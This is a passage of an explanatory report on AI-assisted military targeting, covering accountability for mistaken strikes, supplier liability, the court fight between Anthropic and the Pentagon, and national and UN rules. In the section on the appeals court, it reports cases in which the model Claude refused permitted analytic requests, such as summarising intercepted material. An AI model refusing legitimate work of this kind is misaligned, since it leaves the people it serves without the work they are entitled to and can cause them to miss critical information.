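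To convict an individual of attacking civilians, the Rome Statute requires that the person "intentionally" directed the attack. The Yugoslavia tribunal also convicted people who acted recklessly, meaning they knew of a serious risk and went ahead anyway. Carelessness alone is not enough under either standard. National military law can punish carelessness too. American service members, for example, can face a court martial for negligent dereliction of duty, although the penalties are far lighter than for a war crime.

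### One strike and four small errors

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap". He reasoned that neither their makers nor their users can predict what the machines will do, so it would be unfair to blame either group for it. A hypothetical case shows how far this argument applies to decision support.

Suppose a former weapons depot has become a clinic. A data office receives the correction but leaves it in a queue. A supplier's software team designed the screen to show a record's age only after a click, and an analyst working through a long list doesn't click. The commander approves the strike, having cut review times from 15 minutes to five and never asked how often the records are wrong.

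Suppose that each of these four safeguards normally catches 80 per cent of wrong records, that an error reduces this to 40 per cent, and that the safeguards fail independently. With no errors, about two wrong records in 1,000 get through (0.2⁴). With all four errors, about 130 do (0.6⁴). If any one of the four errors had been avoided, about 43 would still get through. Each error therefore tripled the number of wrong records that got through, yet whoever made it can truthfully say that the strike might well have happened anyway.

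None of them meant to hit a clinic, so a war crimes conviction is very unlikely. Command responsibility doesn't apply either, because no subordinate committed a crime. The analyst and the commander might face discipline for neglect, and the software team would probably face at most a complaint under the contract. But the state fired the missile and has to answer for it unless it can show that the mistake was reasonable. That would be difficult, because its own office already had the correction.

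So this case leaves a gap only in serious criminal punishment, and the software did not create it. If the software team had printed undated paper maps instead, the legal result would be the same. Matthias's argument fits decision support poorly, because engineers can measure how often a model is wrong even if they can't predict which output will be wrong. Software does add more people between the error and the strike, which makes it harder to prove whose error mattered.

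If a commander learns from an audit that 13 per cent of wrong records are getting through and still leaves the review time at five minutes, another mistaken strike looks much more like recklessness. An army can shield its commanders from this knowledge by never auditing, which is a good reason to make audits compulsory.

### Whether the law is missing or only its use

Many lawyers reply that existing law already assigns responsibility at every step, and that the problem is investigations that don't apply it. A lot of history supports them. In 1999 American bombers destroyed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, because planners using outdated maps had mistaken it for a Yugoslav arms agency. The CIA dismissed one officer and disciplined six. The committee that advised the tribunal's prosecutor thought neither the aircrew nor senior leaders should be held criminally responsible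 for another agency's bad information. In 2015 an American gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. Central Command disciplined 16 people but brought no criminal charges, reasoning that nobody had meant to hit a hospital.

Neither case involved AI of the kind now in dispute, and the people responsible largely escaped criminal punishment in both. States sometimes pay compensation, though. The United States paid China $28 million for the embassy and $4.5 million for the dead and injured. In 1996 it agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of those killed on Iran Air Flight 655, without admitting legal liability. In both cases another government had pressed the claim, but a family in Somalia rarely has a government that will do so.

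Campaigners think better investigations won't be enough. *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, by the campaign group Article 36, calls for new rules that would require states to make AI-based targeting traceable and disclose its harms, and bar them from using these systems as the primary basis for life-and-death decisions. The demand for traceability has the best support. Central Command "did not know" whether AI had helped choose its targets in Iraq and Syria, so no investigator could have applied existing law to the software's part in those strikes. A duty to keep records would let investigators apply that law without changing it.

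### The UN mission's findings on Iran

The most prominent outside attempt to apply these rules concerns Minab. On 17 September 2026, the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran said it had reasonable grounds to believe that the United States was responsible for two strikes in February and that both were war crimes, according to Geo News' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026). One strike hit the Minab school. According to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026), in the other an American missile scattered tungsten pellets over a sports complex and homes in Lamerd, killing 22 people.

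"Reasonable grounds" is a much lower standard than the proof a criminal court requires. SABC News' *US may have committed 'war crimes' in Iran* explains that the term means the evidence makes the allegation credible and warrants further investigation. The mission also accused the Iranian authorities of crimes against humanity in their crackdown on protesters.

The main difficulty is proving state of mind. YAC News reports the mission's conclusion that a Tomahawk was aimed at the school, which is compatible with Bloomberg's account that planners mistook the school for a naval building. If they did, a war crimes conviction would need evidence of something worse than the mistake, such as someone knowing the records were unreliable and going ahead. The analyst's 2019 note and the reported warnings about outdated intelligence make that worth investigating, but they don't prove it.

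The Pentagon's unpublished inquiry might answer the question. Hegseth's remark in November that he stood behind every operation against Iran does not address what the planners knew. The International Criminal Court is unlikely to settle the matter, because neither the United States nor Iran is a member. Iran could accept the court's jurisdiction for these events, but Washington could refuse to hand anyone over. The UN Security Council could also refer the case, but the United States could veto the referral.

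### What suppliers owe

Victims have little chance of holding a supplier liable in American courts. Relatives of people killed on Flight 655 sued the United States and companies that helped build the Aegis system on the USS Vincennes. An appeals court dismissed the case in *Koohi v. United States* (1992), reasoning that in combat nobody owes a duty of reasonable care to the people the military directs force against, even by mistake.

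*Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) gives suppliers another defence. The Supreme Court held that a supplier is protected from claims over a product's design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the supplier warned the government of dangers that the supplier knew about and the government did not. The last condition gives companies a reason to disclose faults. But where the *Koohi* rule applies, a supplier that did not disclose a fault could still escape a claim by victims.

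That leaves the contract between the supplier and the government. Palantir says it is not responsible for the data in Maven, but a contract could at least require the supplier to list the checks its software does not perform and train users on that list. Some staff at Central Command expected Maven to flag stale intelligence, and a one-page list might have corrected them. A contract could also guarantee investigators access to the logs and require the supplier to report defects it finds later.

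Giving the supplier access to the logs is more contentious. A company that can see how its model behaves in use can find faults that its own tests missed. But the company would also see which targets an army is considering. A connection that lets it watch the model might even let it interfere, a fear the Pentagon raised about Anthropic.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The terms for the Pentagon allowed work such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) draws on both sides' emails to set out how these two limits led to a rupture between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

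In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the limits came from knowing how the models behave and fail, not from second-guessing the military. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. In January Hegseth ordered that all Pentagon contracts for AI services include the words "any lawful use". At a meeting on 24 February he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers would never hold "any veto power" over his department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would declare it a supply chain risk, or perhaps invoke a law that compels companies to serve national defence.

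At 3:47 p.m. that day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then designated the company a risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a separate court.

| | California district court | Appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a risk | Sabotage or malicious subversion by an adversary | Action by anyone who could deny, disrupt or "otherwise manipulate" the technology |
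| Decision | 27 August 2026, for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, for the Pentagon, by 2 to 1 |
| Effect | Cancelled that designation | The Pentagon may remove Claude and bar contractors from using it in defence work |

Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it a hearing and exceeded the statute. According to National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026), each ground would have been enough on its own. The government's four-page memo justifying its action relied on the claim that Anthropic had a back door into deployed models. The government later dropped that claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin also said that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

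The appeals court gave much more weight to what Claude might refuse to do. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude's design to block work the department considered authorised. The majority did not doubt the company's good intentions but held that motive was irrelevant under this statute. An opinion article, PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), says the record included cases in which Claude had refused requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material describing violence. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as this kind of risk, as quoted in Formosa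 Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

The Pentagon is right to be concerned that if a model declines to summarise an intercepted call because it describes a killing, an analyst may miss the most important report of the day. But the concern isn't unique to Anthropic. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, a description that fits every supplier's model. Testing for refusals before deployment would address the problem more directly than excluding one company.

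On 13 October Anthropic asked the appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

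### Contracts as a form of governance

Anthropic's two limits would have done little about the errors described so far, even if the Pentagon had accepted both, because neither covers a model that helps a person choose targets. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* quotes Amodei as saying that the exceptions he wanted "relate to high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making".

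The limits were also hard to enforce. Lin's order describes them as purely contractual, because Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the Pentagon used Claude. A safeguard in the government version scored the risk of each request, but the company could not see the scores. It would have had to learn of a breach from the press or a whistleblower. Restrictions built into the model work without supervision, but they can also block lawful requests, and they were part of why the appeals court sided with the Pentagon.

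A customer as large as the Pentagon can also replace a supplier whose terms it dislikes. And a contract protects only the parties to it, so a family in Minab could not have invoked Anthropic's terms. A further objection is that voters, who can remove a government whose military policy they oppose, have no say in who runs Anthropic. The Pentagon's preferred wording, "any lawful use", leaves the limits to public law, which is reasonable if someone actually applies that law.

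Contracts are better suited to passing on information. Amodei told the Pentagon in writing that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. If the Pentagon used it for that anyway and it killed the wrong people, officials who had read the warning could hardly call the failure unforeseeable. Suppliers of decision-support software could give similar warnings by stating in the contract how often the software is wrong and in which conditions nobody has tested it. A commander who received that information would find it much harder to argue later that it was reasonable to rely on the software alone.

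## What national rules and international commitments now require

The laws of war apply to every strike, regardless of the software used to plan it, but they don't mention software. American policy, the policies of some allies and several international documents contain more specific rules. Most of these rules are voluntary or cover only weapons that select and attack targets by themselves.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | Does it reach decision support? | Who can enforce it |
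|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 (2012, revised 2023) | The Pentagon | Only inside a weapon system | The Pentagon |
| US ethical principles for AI (2020) | The Pentagon | Yes | The Pentagon |
| US defence act for 2026 | The Pentagon | Yes, through assessments of AI models | Congress |
| US Senate draft for 2027 | Nobody yet | Partly | Congress, if it passes |
| British policy JSP 936 (2024) | The defence ministry and armed forces | Yes | The ministry |
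| NATO principles (2021) | Allies, politically | Yes | Nobody |
| Political Declaration (2023) | States that endorsed it, politically | Yes | Nobody |
| Summit documents (2023–26) | States that endorsed them, politically | Yes | Nobody |
| UN General Assembly resolutions | Nobody | Yes, in the ones on military AI | Nobody |
| UN talks on autonomous weapons | Nobody yet | No | Depends on the final text |

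### The Pentagon's own rules

Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a flexible standard. It also calls for realistic testing and for training that teaches operators what a weapon can and cannot do. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use, although the deputy secretary can waive this review when the military need is urgent.

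The directive covers decision-support software only when it is part of a weapon. It classes a weapon as semi-autonomous if it finds and prioritises possible targets but leaves the selection to an operator. A missile battery that suggests targets fits this definition, but the Maven Smart System, which can also suggest them, does not because it isn't a weapon. Widening the definition to include Maven would subject it to the rules on design, testing and training, but not to senior review, the most demanding safeguard, because semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode are exempt from it.

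The 2023 version of the directive still governed these reviews in July 2026, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). No replacement appears to have been published since. A defence secretary can rewrite the directive without congressional approval but must notify Congress of changes.

The Pentagon's five ethical principles, adopted in 2020, are broader because they apply to all its AI, in combat and elsewhere. They require AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Traceable" means that the relevant staff understand the technology and can audit its methods and data sources. "Reliable" means that each system has well-defined uses and is tested within those uses throughout its life. If the Pentagon had fully applied both principles to Maven, Central Command staff would have known whether the system checked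 for stale intelligence.

The principles still seem to be formally in force, since the directive refers to them and the Pentagon has not announced their withdrawal. But Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026, which aims to make the armed forces "AI-first", has different priorities. Its passage on responsible AI is mainly about keeping ideology out of models and removing suppliers' restrictions on lawful uses. It also states that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (models not behaving as their users intend).

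The strategy covers decision support directly. One of its main projects develops AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in several steps, to help with work ranging from campaign planning to carrying out strikes. The strategy also sets a goal of putting the newest commercial models into use within 30 days of their public release. In the earlier example, a single team needed 750 hours to review 3,000 test targets, so it could not finish in 30 days even if it worked around the clock. Several teams could meet the deadline, but they would need funding and would have to repeat the work for each new model.

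The strategy lets a board waive requirements that come from policy rather than statute. The directive and the ethical principles are both policy, so the board could presumably waive parts of them. The argument for speed is reasonable, because a new model may make fewer mistakes than an old one that has passed more paperwork, but the strategy lets the officials responsible for speed also decide which safeguards are slowing them down.

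### What Congress has enacted and what it is considering

A statute is harder to waive than a Pentagon directive. The defence act for 2026, which became law in December 2025, gives the Pentagon until June 2027 to produce the framework for assessing AI models. It also requires the Pentagon to tell Congress when it waives a review under Directive 3000.09. The framework could cover the models in Maven, but the act does not set a minimum amount of time or evidence for a person reviewing a target.

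The Senate's draft for 2027 goes further. It would require the Pentagon to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment" and to design and use these systems so that commanders and operators keep "ultimate human responsibility" for any use of force. According to the Arms Control Association, this would involve human supervision, ways to intervene or stop the system, manual control if it fails, enough data to monitor it, records of the data and logic used to select targets, and compliance with the law.

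The duty to keep records would be the most useful of these for Maven, because investigators could see which source led to a recommendation. Nobody could establish that for the American strikes in Iraq and Syria in 2024. The duty to provide a way to stop the system would help much less, since an officer who trusts an outdated label has no reason to stop it. The draft covers military AI as well as autonomous weapons, but senators wrote much of it with autonomous weapons in mind.

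It would also require the Pentagon's independent test office to check that systems work "as anticipated in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries". The office has lost about half its staff, and the administration's budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds. Without more testers, the office could only test few systems or test each one lightly.

The draft would ban using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". It leaves out Senator Gillibrand's proposal to ban AI from nuclear targeting, so AI could still recommend targets for nuclear missiles.

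The draft still urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and AI. It would authorise a separate command for autonomous systems and set up a department-wide system for using AI agents, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*. The text on human judgement came largely from two Democrats, Coons and Reed, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. The committee then approved the whole bill by 18 to 9. This suggests that the parties disagree less about human responsibility in principle than about other parts of the bill.

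The House bill concentrates on management, through the incident-reporting programme and the framework for faster deployment described earlier. The two chambers' texts are compatible, so a final act could contain both, or it could keep the rules on faster deployment and drop those on human judgement.

Senate Democrats blocked debate on the act in July for reasons other than AI. They denied the majority the 60 votes it needed, and their leader cited the military action against Iran and the size of the budget, MeriTalk reports. In October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) still urged Congress to add "robust guardrails" to the act, which had no final text by mid-November.

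If the provisions pass, Congress will have to enforce them, because victims can rarely do so in court. It can hold hearings, demand documents and withhold money. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes a small example of withholding money already in the Senate bill, which limits some travel funds until the defence secretary reports on progress in buying software. Congress could also limit funds until it receives a report on how often reviewers reject proposed targets.

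### Britain and NATO

Britain has one of the most detailed published policies. In 2022 its defence ministry adopted five principles for AI, and in November 2024 it turned them into internal rules, JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*. The rules cover all the ministry's AI, including decision support, from design to retirement. Project teams must assess the ethical and safety risks, and each part of the ministry must have a senior officer responsible for AI. As a party to Additional Protocol I, Britain must also review new weapons, means and methods of warfare.

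JSP 936 is an internal policy. Parliament can question ministers about it, but a person outside the ministry can't ask a court to enforce it directly. ASGARD, a prototype British targeting system, would be a good test of the policy. Human Rights Watch notes that during a 2025 exercise in Estonia, ASGARD's promoters presented it as cutting the targeting cycle from hours or days to minutes and so doubling the army's lethality. If the ministry published even a shortened risk assessment of ASGARD, outsiders could see how the ministry's reviewers are supposed to keep up with targeting at that speed.

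NATO adopted six principles for the use of AI in 2021, including lawfulness, human accountability, traceability and reliability. They apply to decision support, which matters in practice because NATO bought a version of the Maven Smart System for its own command in 2025. But NATO has no inspectors who can punish an ally for ignoring the principles. Its influence comes mainly from buying systems and setting technical requirements for allies that want to connect to them.

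### What is known of Israel, China and Russia

Israel's army says its analysts follow internal directives when they examine targets, but it does not appear to have published those directives or any detailed policy on tools such as Lavender. Unlike Britain, Israel has no treaty duty to review new means of warfare. Israeli courts and the army's own lawyers can examine individual decisions, but outsiders have little way to know what standard the army sets for relying on software.

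China's 2021 position paper on military AI calls for human control of weapons and warns against using AI to seek absolute military superiority. In the UN talks, China has supported a ban only on autonomous weapons that meet a narrow definition, which includes being impossible to stop once started. A system that only recommends targets falls far outside that definition. China's armed forces have released few details about how officers must check such recommendations.

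In 2022, Russia's defence ministry approved a policy on weapons that use AI, and it has described the policy to other governments. The policy assigns responsibility to people, but Russia maintains that existing law is enough and opposes new binding limits. The public evidence for all three countries is mostly general statements, so it isn't enough to judge whether their reviewers are more or less careful than American ones.

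### The Political Declaration and the summits

In February 2023 the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. It covers decision support as well as weapons. Endorsing states promise, among other things, to have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, to test systems throughout their life cycles, and to train users to "mitigate the risk of automation bias". The training promise applies more directly to systems that shape what commanders see than most of the language about autonomous weapons does. However, the declaration does not require states to report and has no process for handling complaints.

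The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits at about the same time. Around 60 states endorsed a modest call to action at The Hague in 2023, and a similar number endorsed a more detailed "blueprint for action" in Seoul in 2024. The United States supported both. China endorsed the first but not the second, although InfoCom, a Greek outlet citing Reuters, reports that China endorsed neither.

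Support fell at the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Only 35 of the 85 states that attended signed its 20 principles, which included human responsibility for AI-enabled weapons, risk assessments, thorough testing and training. States also agreed to share information on national oversight, but only where this was "consistent with national security". According to Gamereactor's *USA og Kina nekter å undertegne internasjonal erklæring om militær kunstig intelligens*, France, Germany, Britain and Ukraine signed, but China and the United States did not.

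Delegates told Reuters that tension between Washington and its European allies had made some governments hesitant to sign. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised the process, said some were also uncomfortable endorsing more specific policies. If she is right, fewer governments signed partly because the text had become more demanding. It may therefore be worth more with 35 signatories than a text that 60 governments could sign without changing anything.

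### Votes at the United Nations

The UN General Assembly has voted repeatedly on resolutions about "AI in the military domain", which include decision support, and on separate resolutions about autonomous weapons. Its First Committee, which handles disarmament, votes on each resolution first.

| Subject and vote | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military AI, committee, 2024 | 165 | 2 | 6 |
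| Military AI, committee, 2025 | 163 | 5 | 5 |
| Military AI, full Assembly, 2025 | 167 | 5 | 5 |
| Autonomous weapons, committee, 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 |
| Autonomous weapons, committee, 2026 | 163 | 5 | Not reported |

Only North Korea and Russia opposed the text on military AI in 2024, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* records that the United States, which had supported the 2024 text, voted against its successor in 2025, along with Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia. Argentina, Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua and Saudi Arabia abstained. The committee figures for 2025 come from Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* and, for autonomous weapons, from the campaign Stop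 Killer Robots.

Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against the 2026 text calling for negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026).

These resolutions are not binding, and states have agreed to less than the large majorities suggest. The 2025 text on military AI mainly set up a meeting, which is easy to support, so the United States' vote against the text is more revealing than the 167 votes in favour.

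### The June 2026 exchanges in Geneva

That meeting took place on 15–17 June 2026 and followed the agenda in the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). The resolution opened it to all states, the Red Cross, academics, campaigners and companies. According to the UN office, the organisers had to give the First Committee a written factual summary, but participants did not have to agree on anything. Small Wars Journal (2026) notes that informal UN meetings like this are typically not televised, but calls this one the most formal UN process on military AI so far.

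Arms Control Association's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026) reports that the United States was among the countries that stayed away. According to NDTV, India's ambassador said that responsibility for using force "cannot be transferred to machines" and asked for fair access to AI for developing countries. Other governments may see rules written by the most advanced armies as a way to keep them behind, so a wider agreement will probably have to address access as well as safety.

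GCSP's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026) suggests that the exchanges could grow into a single permanent forum, but that the great powers' reluctance would make this difficult. By October, the European Union and the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing states, were insisting in the UN's First Committee on human control. The United States replied that the UN was the wrong place to debate "superintelligence in the military domain", according to PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire*. Supporters of international rules plan to meet next at a summit in Nairobi in April 2027.

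States may find it easier to agree on research than on rules. All five major nuclear powers, including the United States and Russia, have helped fund a new research centre on AI and security set up by the UN Institute for Disarmament Research. ETV Bharat's *New UN Initiative Will Aim To Tackle The Military Uses Of AI* (2026) reports that the centre was launching a forum on military AI and drafting voluntary guidelines for companies. Robin Geiss, the institute's head, says that AI is entering early warning, reconnaissance and many other areas, which makes it hard to identify the point at which people lose control.

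### The talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. The treaty has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so any party can block an agreement. In September 2026 its expert group adopted a text on how the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons, which also reaffirms the need for human control. Campaigners complained that the United States and Russia, among others, had tried to weaken the text, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Killer-Roboter* (2026). In *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Human Rights Watch argued that the group's "elements for an instrument" were a sufficient basis for a treaty and asked for a mandate to negotiate one within a year.

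Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed such negotiations before the convention's review conference in November, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* reports that about 100 countries favoured binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them.

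The compromise lets the expert group "elaborate" an instrument over two years and recommend its legal status. A binding protocol remains possible, but states have not committed to one. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the compromise a "significant achievement". Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate.

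Even a strong protocol would probably not cover Maven or Lavender. A draft the experts used in 2025 described an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify or select a target and engage it without a person intervening, and an officer who approves each strike is intervening. The protocol could still affect these systems if states agreed that an approval given in a few seconds, without any means of checking the target, does not count as intervention. An army would then have to show that its reviewers do more than press a button, or accept the limits on autonomous weapons.

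### Four ways to govern decision support

The easiest option politically is to apply existing law better. Russia says existing law is enough, and clarifying the rules, training commanders and investigating mistakes requires no new treaty. Human Rights Watch also wants new rules, but its June briefing argues that under existing law an army can't create its own time pressure and then use it to excuse skipping precautions. In the Minab case, Washington's demand for an overwhelming opening attack left only days to approve more than 1,000 targets. On this reading, the rush did not excuse failing to check a building that planners could have examined years earlier. The weakness of relying on existing law is that armies mostly interpret it for themselves and keep the evidence secret.

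A second option would extend the rules for autonomous weapons to decision support. Negotiators already have draft language on testing and human control, and a combined treaty would prevent an army from avoiding the rules by adding a token human approval. But many weapons rules, such as a limit on how long a drone may search for targets, don't suit software like a database. Human Rights Watch also thinks it is a mistake to treat AI as a single weapon, because its effects depend on the data and systems connected to it. Adding such a disputed subject would probably give the states that oppose a treaty another reason to block it.

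The third option is a separate process, which could deal with provenance, review times and data quality without waiting for a weapons treaty. The June exchanges are a possible starting point. Reuters reports that some observers of the November talks also want states to consider a process on autonomous weapons outside the current UN framework. Governments negotiated the treaties banning anti-personnel landmines and cluster munitions outside that framework, but the United States, Russia and China never joined either treaty. Those treaties also worked partly by making a particular object unacceptable, which would be harder to do with an on-screen map that also tracks fuel and spare parts.

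Technical standards are the fourth option. They could require every target file to show the date of its original source, or every supplier to report error rates by terrain. Armies could enforce them by refusing to buy products that don't comply, and a standard shared by NATO members would cover a large market. Engineers from rival states might also agree on a log format more easily than diplomats agree on human control. But a standard can't determine how much civilian harm is acceptable, and if suppliers write it, they may leave out the checks that cost them most.

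Researchers and humanitarian organisations differ on how far regulation should go. Blanchard and Bruun's SIPRI report treats versions of the first three options as defensible. The ICRC wants a binding treaty that bans autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or target people. For decision-support software, it has mainly called for safeguards to prevent it from replacing the judgement of the people bound by the law.

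Human Rights Watch goes furthest, calling for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions until states can meet conditions on data, human control, reliability and transparency. It adds that existing declarations discuss "responsibility" so abstractly that they may obscure duties states already have. A moratorium would stop the most quickly generated target lists, but it could also remove software that spots civilians whom analysts have missed, such as a shepherd. Its effect would depend on the meaning of "basis", because a rule against striking on AI evidence alone would still allow software to search imagery and warn of civilians.

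These options are compatible. Standards and national legislation could improve what commanders see within a few years, while an international process works out which practices all states should give up.

### The fear of losing an advantage

The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said the governments at A Coruña faced a "prisoner's dilemma". Each government wants responsible limits but does not want to restrict itself while rivals carry on. According to InfoCom, he told Reuters that Russia and China were moving very fast, which he thought made both faster development and work on responsible use more urgent.

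Suppose a safeguard is worth 3 points to the state that adopts it, because its forces make fewer mistakes, and 2 points to its rival, whose civilians are safer. If only one state adopts the safeguard, it also loses 5 points of military advantage to the other. Each state then gets 5 points if both adopt the safeguard, 0 if neither does, −2 if it adopts alone, and 7 if only its rival adopts.

| | Rival adopts the safeguard | Rival does not |
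|---|---|---|
| State adopts the safeguard | 5 | −2 |
| State does not | 7 | 0 |

Whatever the rival does, the state gains by refusing the safeguard, so both refuse and each gets 0 instead of 5. This is the minister's dilemma, and a reliable agreement would help both sides. But if the safeguard reduces the state's advantage by only 1 point, the state gets 5 instead of 3 when the rival adopts it and 2 instead of 0 when the rival does not, so it should adopt the safeguard without waiting for anyone else.

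Many of the measures discussed in earlier sections seem to put an army at little disadvantage. Expiry dates on old records and logs of what a commander saw would take little time during an attack, and an army can vet fixed buildings before a war begins. A minimum review time for mobile missile launchers is riskier, because a launcher can escape and fire. Governments therefore have good reason to negotiate limits on speed, but competition is a weak excuse for keeping a decade-old label. Governments also fear sharing information about targeting software, because it could show a rival how to deceive it.

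### Why outsiders cannot easily check compliance

Inspectors can count missiles or measure a warhead store, but a decision support system has no comparable physical sign. The same computers may run a targeting tool in the morning and a supply tool in the afternoon, and someone can lower a detection threshold in seconds and restore it before an inspection.

The results of a strike reveal little about the review that preceded it. Suppose a state promises 15 minutes of review for every target and strikes 500 targets a day. The reviews would take 125 hours a day, which 11 people on 12-hour shifts could cover. If reviewers spend only five minutes on each target, four people are enough. Observers who see only the damage can't tell whether the state kept its promise. They would need staff records and logs, which would also show what the state was planning to attack and how it collected its intelligence.

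One partial remedy is to make later edits to the logs detectable without revealing their contents. Each day, a headquarters could calculate a cryptographic fingerprint of its logs, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one character, and deposit it with a neutral body. An investigator who later gained access to the logs could use the code to check whether anyone had edited them since. The investigator could not tell from the code whether the headquarters had logged everything, or whether the reviewer had read the sources listed.

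States could also let outsiders test a demonstration version of a system, though the version used in war might have different data and settings. Allies could inspect one another's systems, since they already share some secrets. Evidence about rivals' systems will probably still come mostly from leaks, court cases and investigations on the ground. The fullest accounts of Lavender came from Israeli officers who spoke anonymously, and a sworn declaration by the Pentagon's AI chief disclosed Grok's part in the Iran campaign.

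Some promises are easier to check because they require a government to publish something, such as its review policy, its error rates or its estimates of civilian casualties. Outsiders can see whether it has done so, and can compare the casualty estimates with what investigators find at the sites of strikes. The A Coruña principles encourage only the sharing of information on national oversight, and let each state withhold whatever it considers a matter of national security.
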